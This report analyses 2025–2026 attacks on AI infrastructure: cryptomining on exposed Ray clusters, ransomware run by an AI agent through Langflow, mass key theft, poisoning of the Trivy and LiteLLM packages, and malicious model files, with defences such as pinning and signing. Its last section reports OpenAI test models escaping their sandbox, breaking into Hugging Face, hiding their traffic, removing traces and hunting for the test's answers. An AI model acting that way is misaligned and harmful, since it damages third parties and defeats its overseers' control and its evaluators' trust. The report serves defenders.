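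*AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reports that the security company TXOne also saw established botnet families exploiting the same opening. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator, who can usually switch it from mining to flooding websites with traffic or renting out access. The owner of an infected cluster therefore cannot assume that the intruder will install only a miner.

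Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet in late 2025, up from a few thousand when it published its first report. The figure covers only exposure, though some accounts could give the impression that attackers had taken over all of the servers. FastNetMon calls them 230,000 clusters, which would mean many more machines, since one cluster can contain hundreds.

### What mining costs the owner

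XMRig, the miner used in the later wave, is best known for mining Monero and so makes poor use of expensive AI chips. If mining on AI servers earned more than their rent, people would rent them to mine until the rent rose. A thief mining on a server with eight H100 chips probably earns well under the $540 a day it costs to rent, but pays neither the rent nor the electricity.

The owner can lose much more than the thief gains. In many training runs, all the machines work on one step together and exchange results before starting the next, so the run moves at the speed of the slowest machine. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 125 such servers, or 1,000 chips, and a miner on one server makes each step there take 20% longer. The other 124 servers have to wait, and the run takes 36 days:

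- Cost of the whole cluster: 1,000 chips × $2.82 × 24 hours = about $68,000 a day
- Owner's loss: 6 extra days × $68,000 = about $406,000
- Upper limit on the thief's income: 36 days × $540 = about $19,400

A miner that uses only spare processor capacity would do less damage, which is presumably another reason for the 60% limit. Operators can look for a machine that is consistently slower than the rest, or for connections to mining services, which a training job never needs. Blocking outgoing connections by default would also have stopped a job from downloading the later scripts.

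### JadePuffer and the destroyed database

Extortion attacks on AI systems have a much shorter history. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out end to end. Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer. CyberScoop dates the attack to late June 2026.

The attacker got in through Langflow, a free program for building AI applications, where a missing login check let anyone run code on the server. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* notes that Langflow's makers had fixed the flaw in April 2025, more than a year before the attack. The AI agent searched the server for keys to AI services, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. It also tried default passwords on nearby storage and databases, and set up a task that contacted the attacker every 30 minutes.

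The main target was a separate server with no obvious connection to AI. It held a database of settings that the company's programs needed in order to find and connect to one another. The agent logged in with an administrator's password, encrypted all 1,342 settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted entire databases. According to a comment in its code, the attacker had already copied the data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

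The attack was apparently meant to extort money, but it effectively destroyed the data. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so paying would not have helped the victim. The payment address was also doubtful, because it appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. It belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, so Clark could not tell whether the attacker owned the wallet or the AI model had repeated the address from its training data.

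Clark argues that an AI agent carried out the attack, citing more than 600 separate programs full of explanatory comments that a person would rarely write in code meant for a single use. In one sequence, the agent fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. However, HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* quotes Clark as saying that a human chose the victim and set up the servers, and adds that someone had obtained the database password in an earlier break-in. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes an analyst who thinks the lost key points to an amateur.

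### ENCFORGE

In July the attacker returned to the same Langflow server with a more professional tool. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes ENCFORGE, a ransomware program that looks for about 180 types of file, including saved states of training runs, finished model weights, training datasets and the vector indexes that let AI applications search documents by meaning. The ransom note gives the same email address as the June attack.

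Clark concludes that ENCFORGE was designed to attack AI systems. The best evidence is its built-in help text, which uses two model formats to show how to add more file types. One is for LoRA adapters, small files that hold the changes made when a company fine-tunes an existing model. The list of targeted file types is less conclusive. Clark names 22 types associated with AI and data science, out of about 180, but the list also includes Apple office documents and stored passwords. ENCFORGE could therefore do a lot of damage on an ordinary company computer too.

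The Langflow program was running in a container, which normally keeps an intruder away from the rest of the machine. But the container had access to the control channel of Docker, the software that creates containers. The agent could use that channel to create a new container with access to every file on the machine. It wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes, correcting errors as it went. Clark advises keeping Docker's control channel out of application containers, since Langflow doesn't need it.

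It is unclear whether ENCFORGE encrypted anything. The agent tried to download it but failed, probably because it requested the wrong file name. Sysdig's researchers found the program under a name that began with a dot. The agent's last script was supposed to copy ENCFORGE from its intended download folder, run it, and count the encrypted files. Clark does not report the result of that count or mention a later, successful download.

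The server may not have belonged to a real victim either. In the first report, Clark mentions "planted" text that the agent read and a file it saved inside a "jail" (a confined environment). The server also still had the same old flaw after Sysdig published its findings. These details would fit a honeypot, though Clark does not call the server one. ZeroFox instead treats the server as the original victim's and the attacker's return as a sign of continued access.

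Some later accounts are more definite than Clark's evidence supports. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports "significant financial and operational harm" from ENCFORGE. Brandefense's *Agentic ransomware* notes that no government agency or other independent body has confirmed the JadePuffer case.

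ENCFORGE is still good evidence of what one criminal wanted, because someone spent time on a reusable program that includes model files among its targets and gave the July run a label that suggests a list of several targets. By August 2026, ZeroFox had not seen another group copy JadePuffer's AI-run attacks, but it expected others to start targeting model files within two quarters.

### Why a lost checkpoint is expensive

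A company can often recover a lost document from an email or a colleague's laptop, or write it again in a few hours. A checkpoint, the saved state of a training run, contains the result of all the computing up to that point. Checkpoint files are so large that a company may keep only a few, all on the same storage. Repeating the run after losing them gives a similar model with different weights, so the company also has to repeat its tests.

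Clark puts the cost of replacing a company's fine-tuned model at $75,000 to $500,000, without showing the calculation. Renting a server with eight H100 chips for a month costs only about $16,000. Clark attributes most of the cost to repeated experimental runs and engineers' time. Some of that work would not have to be repeated after an attack, because engineers who remember which settings worked can skip the failed experiments. The estimate therefore seems to fit the cost of building a model for the first time better than the cost of rebuilding it.

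If the ransomware also encrypts the training data, the company has to reconstruct the data before it can retrain the model. Clark notes that many companies keep both on the same machine. A vector index is easier to replace if the documents it was built from survive. A company that runs a free model without changing it loses very little, since it can download the model again.

Clark also writes that companies often cannot restore encrypted models from backups as they can business files. The obstacle is companies' backup habits, since a backup restores a model file exactly, like any other file. If an attacker encrypted every checkpoint on day 30 in the example of the 1,000-chip cluster, a company with no other copy would lose about $2 million of computing. An offline copy from the night before would reduce the loss to at most $68,000, plus the time needed to clean the cluster.

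Backup copies of checkpoints have to be kept where the cluster cannot alter or delete them. Training jobs need write access to the checkpoint storage, so an intruder who controls the cluster can usually overwrite or delete the files there. Clark recommends offline copies or storage that nobody can alter. Either would remove most of the ENCFORGE operator's leverage, because the program cannot send data anywhere and the operator therefore has nothing to threaten to publish. A gang that copied the weights before encrypting them could still threaten to publish them.

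### React2Keys

The most recent large campaign targeted keys. The security company CloudSEK reports the theft of more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims in *React2Keys*, published on 30 November 2026. Many of the credentials were keys that programs use, though Fadilpašić (2026) calls them logins in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) dates the main run to 9–19 November.

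The attacker used React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website-building software that had been disclosed about a year earlier. According to IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026), the attacker found targets through the public logs where issuers record new website security certificates. The attacker's program checked six of these logs every three minutes, so a new, unpatched site could come under attack within minutes of going online.

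The attacker could run code on a vulnerable server with a single request. The code collected passwords and keys from the server's settings and files, including keys to AI providers, cloud platforms, payment services and cryptocurrency exchanges. It also opened connections to the victims' databases and copied source code. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker tested the credentials and stockpiled the valuable ones.

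Some of the stolen credentials helped pay for the campaign. The attacker used AI services to test stolen keys, and Fadilpašić reports that victims paid for most of the operation. AIAIAI.FYI's *React2Keys campaign stole 50,000+ credentials from 19,000 hosts via React2Shell flaw* (2026) gives the example of stolen access to Claude Code, which lets a thief run requests at the victim's expense. This is LLMjacking in support of further theft, so stealing more credentials can also make the next attack cheaper.

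CloudSEK's evidence is unusually direct because its researchers recovered the attacker's own toolkit and a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data. Unlike a decoy, which records only attempts, the log shows what the attacker collected, though it may include expired keys, duplicates and material from decoys. CloudSEK links the compromised systems to more than 400 organisations. This is far fewer than the 19,000 victims, so most of the victims seem to be individual servers.

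The 19,000 machines attacked in React2Keys were web servers, not AI systems. But a thief with a company's cloud key may be able to rent GPU servers in its name or copy models from its storage, without finding a flaw in the AI software. Fixing React2Shell does not cancel the stolen keys. ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker also left a key of their own on servers, which allows them to log in after the owner installs the fix.

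Similar campaigns came earlier. *59K Servers Hacked in 48 Hours* (Underhill, 2025) describes one that compromised 59,000 web servers in December 2025 to collect cloud credentials. Another group used React2Shell to break into at least 766 systems, according to SecurityWeek. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operator who used AI agents to fix problems in the attack software, check stolen access and pick out the most valuable victims. The largest of these totals is also the oldest, so they don't show steady growth in the number of servers per campaign.

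### Attackers' aims in the known cases

| Campaign | Way in | Apparent aim | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, 2023–2024 | Ray clusters without a login | Computing power and data | Control of thousands of servers |
| ShadowRay's later wave, 2025 | The same | Mining, with some data theft and DDoS attacks | Computing power on numerous clusters |
| JadePuffer, June 2026 | A flaw in Langflow, then a stolen password | Extortion | One unnamed victim's databases |
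| ENCFORGE, July 2026 | The same flaw in Langflow | Extortion | None confirmed |
| React2Keys, November 2026 | A flaw in website software | Keys to use, and perhaps to sell | More than 50,000 credentials |

Five campaigns are too few to give meaningful percentages, but they fit what the honeypot studies found. Criminals mostly want AI systems for computing power and keys, which they can use or sell without negotiating with anyone. Both extortion cases come from a single attacker. That attacker's switch from a database in June to model files in July suggests that extortionists have the same aim as before and will target whatever they think the victim would be hurt most by losing.

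None of the five looks like espionage. ZeroFox mentions a Chinese state-linked group that used Anthropic's Claude to spy on about 30 targets in 2025, but Claude was the attacker's tool in that case. Spies may well be interested in training clusters, but their intrusions may be harder to notice than mining. A miner runs day and night, contacts outside services and spreads to any machine it can reach, including decoys, while someone who copies a set of weights may need only a few hours and leaves everything working.

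The attackers in these campaigns found most of their victims by searching the internet for open or unpatched servers. This method tends to find small companies, universities and test systems. The largest training clusters are usually on private networks protected by security teams, and none of the five campaigns includes a confirmed attack on one. The operators of these clusters may have avoided such attacks, failed to notice them or not disclosed them. A company that loses computing time but no customer data often has little obligation to report it, and an internet-wide scan would not detect an employee sabotaging a training run.

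ZeroFox sees a similar bias in reports of AI-run ransomware. Careless beginners are the most likely to get caught, while established gangs have good reasons to keep their tools private, so the public cases probably understate what criminals can do. The number of articles about a case is also a poor measure of how much independent evidence there is. At least five publications covered React2Keys within two days, all relying on CloudSEK's research.

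## Attacks through software packages and model repositories

Attackers can hide code in software packages and models that owners of AI servers download and install. The code then runs even on servers in private networks, which internet scans cannot reach. Poisoned packages have led to large thefts of keys and at least one ransomware attack. Researchers have also found malicious and unsafe model files, but there is much less evidence that these have harmed anyone.

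### How one stolen key leads to the next

Most programs depend on packages from public collections, such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) or npm for JavaScript. A project's maintainers or their automated build system upload new releases to the collection using a secret token. Anyone who steals the token can publish a release under the project's name without changing its source code.

Most malicious uploads to PyPI are new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some have names that resemble those of popular packages, so the attacker has to wait for someone to mistype a name or persuade someone to install the malicious package. A poisoned release of a genuine package reaches the project's existing users as an ordinary update. If it steals publishing tokens from the developers who install it, the attackers can poison those developers' packages too.

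Attackers still need a first token, and *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), guidance from Google and its Mandiant business, describes one way to get it. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and some build systems automatically process each proposal with access to the project's tokens. A stranger can write a proposal that makes such a system reveal those tokens.

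In an early AI case in 2022, attackers compromised a dependency of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. This exposed users' SSH keys, which administrators use to log in to other machines (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*).

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM, the model gateway that attracted key thieves in the honeypot studies, is also a library that developers build into their own programs. Some AI agent frameworks and tool servers include it, so people can install it without knowing. According to PyPI, it is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week. A poisoned release can therefore reach the gateways that hold companies' AI keys, as well as developers' machines and build systems, which hold many other keys.

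The attackers got to LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. They had already poisoned Trivy in March 2026. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that their build system used Trivy without specifying an approved version, so it ran the poisoned one. All steps of the build shared one environment where the keys for publishing releases were permanently available, so Trivy could read them even though it did not need them.

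On 24 March the attackers used a stolen token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The first had malicious code in the gateway program. The second, uploaded 13 minutes later according to Integrity360, added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so a victim did not have to use LiteLLM for the code to run. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the code searched for, including cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and the tokens that control Kubernetes clusters. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

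A mistake by the attackers exposed the theft. The file they added kept starting new copies of itself until the computer crashed, and researchers at FutureSearch investigated. Trend Micro suggests that with better code, the attackers might have gone on stealing keys unnoticed.

LiteLLM says the releases were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible because Integrity360 says FutureSearch made its discovery 69 minutes after the first upload.

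PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two poisoned versions. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have had about 258,000 installations in that period. The poisoned versions therefore made up about 46% of installations, which matches PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations fetch the latest version. Most of the other users had specified an older version.

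The number of victims is much smaller than the number of downloads, since one company's build system may install the same package hundreds of times a day. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) cites a CloudSEK analysis that found stolen secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. Australian police estimate that the whole campaign, including the attacks on other software, compromised more than 1,000 organisations (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The police may be counting only organisations that the attackers went on to break into, since the attackers may not have used every secret they stole.

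### The wider campaign

The group behind the attack is usually called TeamPCP, but Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls it TGR-CRI-1135. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* (2026) reports that the group added malicious code to over 500 pieces of software in about 20 attacks. It cites *Wired* for these numbers, while TechSpot attributes them to the security company Socket, so they probably come from a single estimate.

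The best-documented attacks show how access to one project led to another:

| Date in 2026 | Software or company | Connection to other thefts |
|---|---|---|
| March | Trivy | Exposed the publishing keys of projects that used it |
| 24 March | LiteLLM | The attackers used a key exposed through Trivy |
| 27 March | Telnyx, a package for phone services | PyPI traces this attack to Trivy as well |
| 22 April | KICS, a security scanner from Checkmarx | Stolen npm tokens then let the attackers poison a package from the password manager Bitwarden |
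| May | GitHub | A GitHub developer installed a poisoned code extension |

The April entry comes from Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP’s Supply Chain Attacks*. The May entry comes from Krebs, who reports that TeamPCP claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's code repositories. Security scanners such as Trivy and KICS make good targets because companies run them inside build systems, close to valuable keys. *Warning Over “Industrialized” Cyber-Attacks by Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the Trivy attack alone compromised 10,000 automated build processes and exposed more than 500,000 credentials.

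TeamPCP has claimed victims that are well known in AI, including PyTorch Lightning, a tool for training models, and the French company Mistral AI, according to CyberScoop. Paganini (2026), in *FBI*, reports that one of the group's campaigns also affected two OpenAI employees. These cases brought attackers closer to leading AI companies than the attacks on open servers did, but none of these reports describes stolen model weights or a damaged training run.

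TeamPCP also encouraged others to copy it. In May it released the code of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads by adding itself to packages whose publishing keys it has stolen. According to Krebs, the group ran a contest with a $1,000 prize for the largest attack using the worm, measured by downloads of the poisoned packages. It also offered to buy any useful access that contestants gained. Unit 42 expects the release to make later attacks harder to attribute, so counts of the group's victims after May could include other attackers' victims.

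Other attackers use the same route for different purposes. In March 2026, North Korean hackers tricked the maintainer of axios, an npm package with more than 100 million weekly downloads, and published versions of it that installed a hidden remote-access program. Vanderlee and Carrera report that the malicious versions were available for less than three hours but affected Google's customers in at least 13 countries.

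The number of known malicious open-source packages increased by 1,444%, or about 15-fold, between 2024 and 2025, according to Open Source Security Foundation figures reproduced by Vanderlee and Carrera. The increase reflects both attackers' activity and researchers' efforts to find such packages, and a lookalike that nobody installed counts as much as LiteLLM.

### From stolen keys to extortion

The poisoned packages gave TeamPCP access to many organisations before it had chosen which ones to exploit. According to Wiz research summarised on ramimac.me, a site that tracks the group, the attackers first tested the stolen keys automatically. Within 24 hours they were listing the victims' cloud users, servers and storage. Vanderlee and Carrera also report attempts to move from compromised AI software into the rest of a company's network.

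TeamPCP then sold stolen data or worked with groups that specialise in extortion. Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* reports that TeamPCP and Vect, a ransomware group, announced a partnership. Unit 42 shows a 25 March forum post about it, from the day after the LiteLLM attack, so TeamPCP was looking for ways to profit from its access almost immediately. TeamPCP also worked with the extortion group LAPSUS$, which threatened to publish victims' data.

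Some evidence suggests the partnership with Vect led to attacks. Palmer reports that Sophos confirmed at least one attack that used Vect's ransomware with credentials from TeamPCP. LevelBlue found that the latest victims on Vect's website appeared to have been posted on TeamPCP's behalf. One confirmed case is a small number compared with hundreds of thousands of stolen credentials, but investigators often cannot tell where an intruder got a password.

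Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) explains that a fault in Vect's software makes it discard three of the four random values needed to decrypt any file above 128 kilobytes, so not even the attackers can restore the file. Model weights and saved training runs are almost always far larger than this, so a company with no backup would lose them even if it paid the ransom.

TeamPCP's members may have different motives. CyberScoop quotes an expert who thinks they care more about their reputation among hackers and about causing "as much damage and mayhem as possible" than about extortion payments. Krebs quotes a Google analyst who describes the group as a community of skilled individuals without a single operator. But the group offered GitHub's source code for sale, and according to HSToday's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks Impacting Widely Used Software Tools*, the FBI says it extorted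 victims. Money therefore seems to have been one important aim.

In August 2026, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23. Police call them "principal participants" in the group and accuse them of taking payment in cryptocurrency. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Police had not ruled out further arrests.

The campaign is good evidence that some criminals now collect access on a large scale before deciding how to use it, but it does not show that they have lost interest in data or ransom. After one group gains access, another can use it to demand a ransom, as with the rapid hand-offs in Mandiant's cases.

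### Models that run code when they load

Loading a downloaded model can also run an attacker's code, for example if the model is a pickle file with malicious instructions. SafeTensors, a newer format, stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading a SafeTensors file does not run any code from the file.

Researchers who invent a new kind of model may need to include Python code that tells the computer how to use the model's weights. Popular loading software runs this code only if the user turns on a setting that trusts the repository. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts, even if the weights are in SafeTensors format.

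Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how common such code is on five model-sharing sites. The largest, Hugging Face, had about 2.1 million models. Siddiq and colleagues used labels and file names to find repositories with custom code, then checked the code with several programs, including Bandit and Semgrep, which look for risky programming practices. The last two columns show the share of these repositories where each program found a problem.

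| Site | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% |

Only a small share of models use custom code, but some important ones do. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model that users load with the trust setting on. People who get used to switching it on for reputable models may do the same for a stranger's modified copy. An attacker could also take over a trusted publisher's account, much as TeamPCP took over LiteLLM's releases.

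The percentages from Bandit and Semgrep are better read as signs of careless programming than as estimates of how many models are dangerous, because most of the problems they found are not attacks. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings came from a single low-risk habit in how programmers check for errors. Semgrep's findings are more serious, since about two-thirds of those it classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe data loading. Their results also differ on which sites are worse. Bandit found problems in a much larger share of OpenCSG's repositories than ModelScope's, while Semgrep found the opposite.

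Siddiq and colleagues also tried four security tools, including PickleScan and ModelScan, which look for malicious instructions in model files. The tools found nothing in the code that could run during loading. This is weak evidence of safety because they mainly examine saved model files and can miss the riskiest part of a repository, the Python code next to those files.

Scanners can miss attacks inside model files too. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes earlier research in which carefully written pickle files got past PickleScan. Other researchers have built harmful behaviour into a model's calculations, where a search for suspicious loading instructions would not find it. Others have used configuration files to run code without changing the model file.

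Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier studies that found malicious pickle models on public sites. The models contained code to steal credentials or give an outsider control of the user's computer. The studies do not establish how many people loaded these models or what they lost.

### How far unsafe models spread

Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They searched GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in the code of 5,040 projects. They also found flagged models in 1,239 Spaces, which are applications hosted on Hugging Face.

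One flagged sentiment-analysis model had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub projects. Other developers had made 24 new models from it, and only four of those had switched to SafeTensors. A developer who adapts such a model can therefore pass on its unsafe format without adding anything harmful.

But a flagged model has not necessarily been used in an attack. The one that appeared most often in the GitHub code was Hugging Face's own test model, which developers mainly use for automated checks. The study also counts mentions of a model's name, which does not prove that the program still works or that anyone has run it. The totals therefore measure how many projects could be exposed rather than how many have been breached.

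Nguyen and colleagues then looked for common patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether someone had altered it. Some projects passed a flagged model straight to the loading software with the trust setting on. But the method returned only the 50 most frequent patterns for each programming framework, so it could have missed checks that a few developers had added. It would also miss checks that a company makes before the model reaches the program.

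### Harmless weights with altered code around them

Arif and colleagues tested an attack that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Users' text usually reaches a model through a program called a wrapper, which arranges the text into a prompt and then formats the model's answer. Configuration files control some of the wrapper's behaviour. An attacker who alters the wrapper can change what users see even if the weights pass every check.

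In the experiment, the wrapper changed the answer only if it contained a hidden marker that matched a coded value in the configuration file, and if nobody had significantly edited it. Someone who inspected only one of the two files would have struggled to recognise the trick. Arif and colleagues tried it on 15 models, and the hidden check worked correctly every time. In their main test of five recent models, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs. The trick added less than 0.5% to the response time on average.

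The changes were deliberately harmless, such as a banner or an extra disclaimer. Attempts to reorder recommendations succeeded only 17% of the time, mainly because many answers contained no suitable list. A real attacker might use the same position to promote a product or add false advice, but the experiment did not test whether users would believe the altered answers.

The attack is also limited in practice because the hidden check needs a secret key, which the attacker leaves out of the published files and must supply when the program runs. A stranger who downloads the files would not normally have this key, so the attacker would need some influence over the victim's setup. Anyone who can get a victim to run an altered wrapper may be able to do worse things than change the model's answers. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that checking the weights alone is not enough.

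### What pinning, short-lived tokens and signing would have stopped

**Pinning** means specifying the exact version of a package to install. The safest form also records a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so that the installer rejects a replaced file. If LiteLLM's build system had pinned a clean copy of Trivy this way, it would not have run the poisoned one. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with the software it needs, were not affected because the image used pinned versions.

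PyPI warns that version labels on GitHub can be moved to different code, and recommends pinning the code's unique identifier instead. Pinning protects users only until they update, when they still need to choose a safe new version.

Waiting before installing each update can help users avoid malicious versions that are quickly removed. PyPI suggests a delay of about three days. Even one day would have been enough to avoid the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and axios, which were each available for less than four hours. However, waiting also delays urgent fixes. Attackers tried to exploit the LiteLLM flaw of April 2026 within five days of its disclosure, so a three-day delay would have used up most of the time for installing the fix. Some update tools therefore exempt security fixes from the delay.

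**Short-lived tokens** would have made the theft from LiteLLM's build system much less useful. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers, the build system requests a new short-lived token for each release. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted this after the attacks. But malicious code that runs during a release could still use the token before it expires. Dholakia and Jaff are therefore separating the tests and security scans from the step that publishes releases, so that a compromised scanner cannot reach the publishing token.

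**Signing** lets users check who produced a file and whether anyone has changed it. The attackers uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions directly to PyPI, so a required signature from the normal build process would have exposed the fake releases. This works only if users' installers check the signature and the attackers have not stolen the signing key. The LiteLLM attackers would probably have stolen a key stored with the project's other secrets. LiteLLM has since started signing its Docker images, and Trusted Publishers can provide similar proof for its PyPI packages.

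Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old. This rule would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, although Vanderlee and Carrera connect the two. According to LiteLLM's own account, the attackers published new versions, which the rule allows.

These measures also don't stop attackers from using keys they have already stolen, so LiteLLM told anyone who had installed a malicious version to replace every key on the affected machine.

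A model's signature has to cover everything that affects how it runs. When Arif and colleagues signed the weights but left out the wrapper and configuration files, the altered output still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases. Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack, provided the signature comes from the original publisher, not the person who made the changes.

Pinning a model repository keeps its code from changing after a developer has reviewed it, but the pin does not cover any files that code downloads when it runs. Bandit found 4,415 places in the Hugging Face repositories where custom code downloads more code without checking its integrity.

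## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face by taking advantage of something any site for sharing models and datasets has to do, which is open strangers' files on its own servers. It is the best-documented break-in at an AI platform, because outside investigators, Hugging Face, and the company whose models carried out the attack have all published accounts.

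### From a dataset to the internal network

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face. Programs called workers then read the files so that visitors can see the first rows or search the contents. Some datasets include settings or code that tell a worker how to read them, so workers may process instructions written by an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls this pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

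Hugging Face's worker machines were useful to an intruder because they held passwords and tokens and ran inside the clusters that served the live site.

The agents first took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. On 10 July they found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The next day they uploaded a malicious dataset. A worker that read it also returned files from its own machine, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. Other malicious datasets made workers, eventually 41 of them, run the agents' commands.

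After that, the agents relied mostly on stolen credentials. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services company noze, describes how each one led to others. The most damaging belonged to a shared tool that connected several clusters, because someone had mistakenly given its account full administrator rights. The agents also found a VPN key, which let them join Hugging Face's private network and reach 181 devices.

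Accounts differ on how much control the shared credential gave. According to noze, it gave administrator access to several clusters. OpenAI confirms administrator-level access to one cluster and says that in another, the agents started a container that had control of its host machine. In OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running their first command on a worker to controlling machines in more than one cluster.

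The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers, found that the agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test.

The agents controlled the hijacked workers through public websites, including Hugging Face itself, without setting up a server of their own. They left commands and collected results on these sites. Security tools often block traffic to suspicious addresses, but these sites had good reputations.

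### The forensic record

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces its summary, which dates the first action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July. Investigators recovered the agents' own logs from the base at Modal and matched them with Hugging Face's records. The daily figures, which noze lists, show a slow search followed by a rapid spread:

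| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up the base and a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into workers and spreading through clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and removing traces |

About 44% of the 17,600 actions took place on Saturday, 11 July, at an average of five a minute. Most of the 17,600 failed, so the total is a better measure of effort than of harm. It includes only the actions investigators could recover.

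The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by working out the scrambling method. If Hugging Face had relied on that search to decide which keys to replace, it could have left many stolen keys working.

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI models can hack. The agents also read an internal database and some records of users' searches, but network records rule out bulk copying of the database.

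The company found no tampering with other customers' models, datasets or applications. Its published packages and container images still matched their expected checksums, so the attack had not spread to users through them.

The agents gained write access to Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes. OpenAI later reported that the agents modified a private repository and submitted a draft change, which started an automated build. The draft never reached a released product. The two accounts could both be true if the branch containing the draft no longer existed when Hugging Face checked.

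*Swarm traces* reports decoding more than 80,000 pieces of attack material by following links that the agents had left on a public link-shortening site. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings. This corroborates the account of the agents' methods, but only Hugging Face has the records needed to show what the agents left alone. The links had stayed public for over two months and contained some of the company's keys, which Hugging Face had revoked in July.

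Hugging Face closed the two routes through its dataset workers, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, says the company had to rebuild about a third of its systems. That figure is uncertain because the company's first account doesn't include it.

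### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI's models

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know who was responsible. It recognised the work of AI agents and suggested that their operator was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely available model with no safeguards. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a sign of a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking.

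OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity in its research systems, and they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which helped the companies realise on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident.

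On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been using ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model, after reducing their refusals to help with hacking. The models left a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers.

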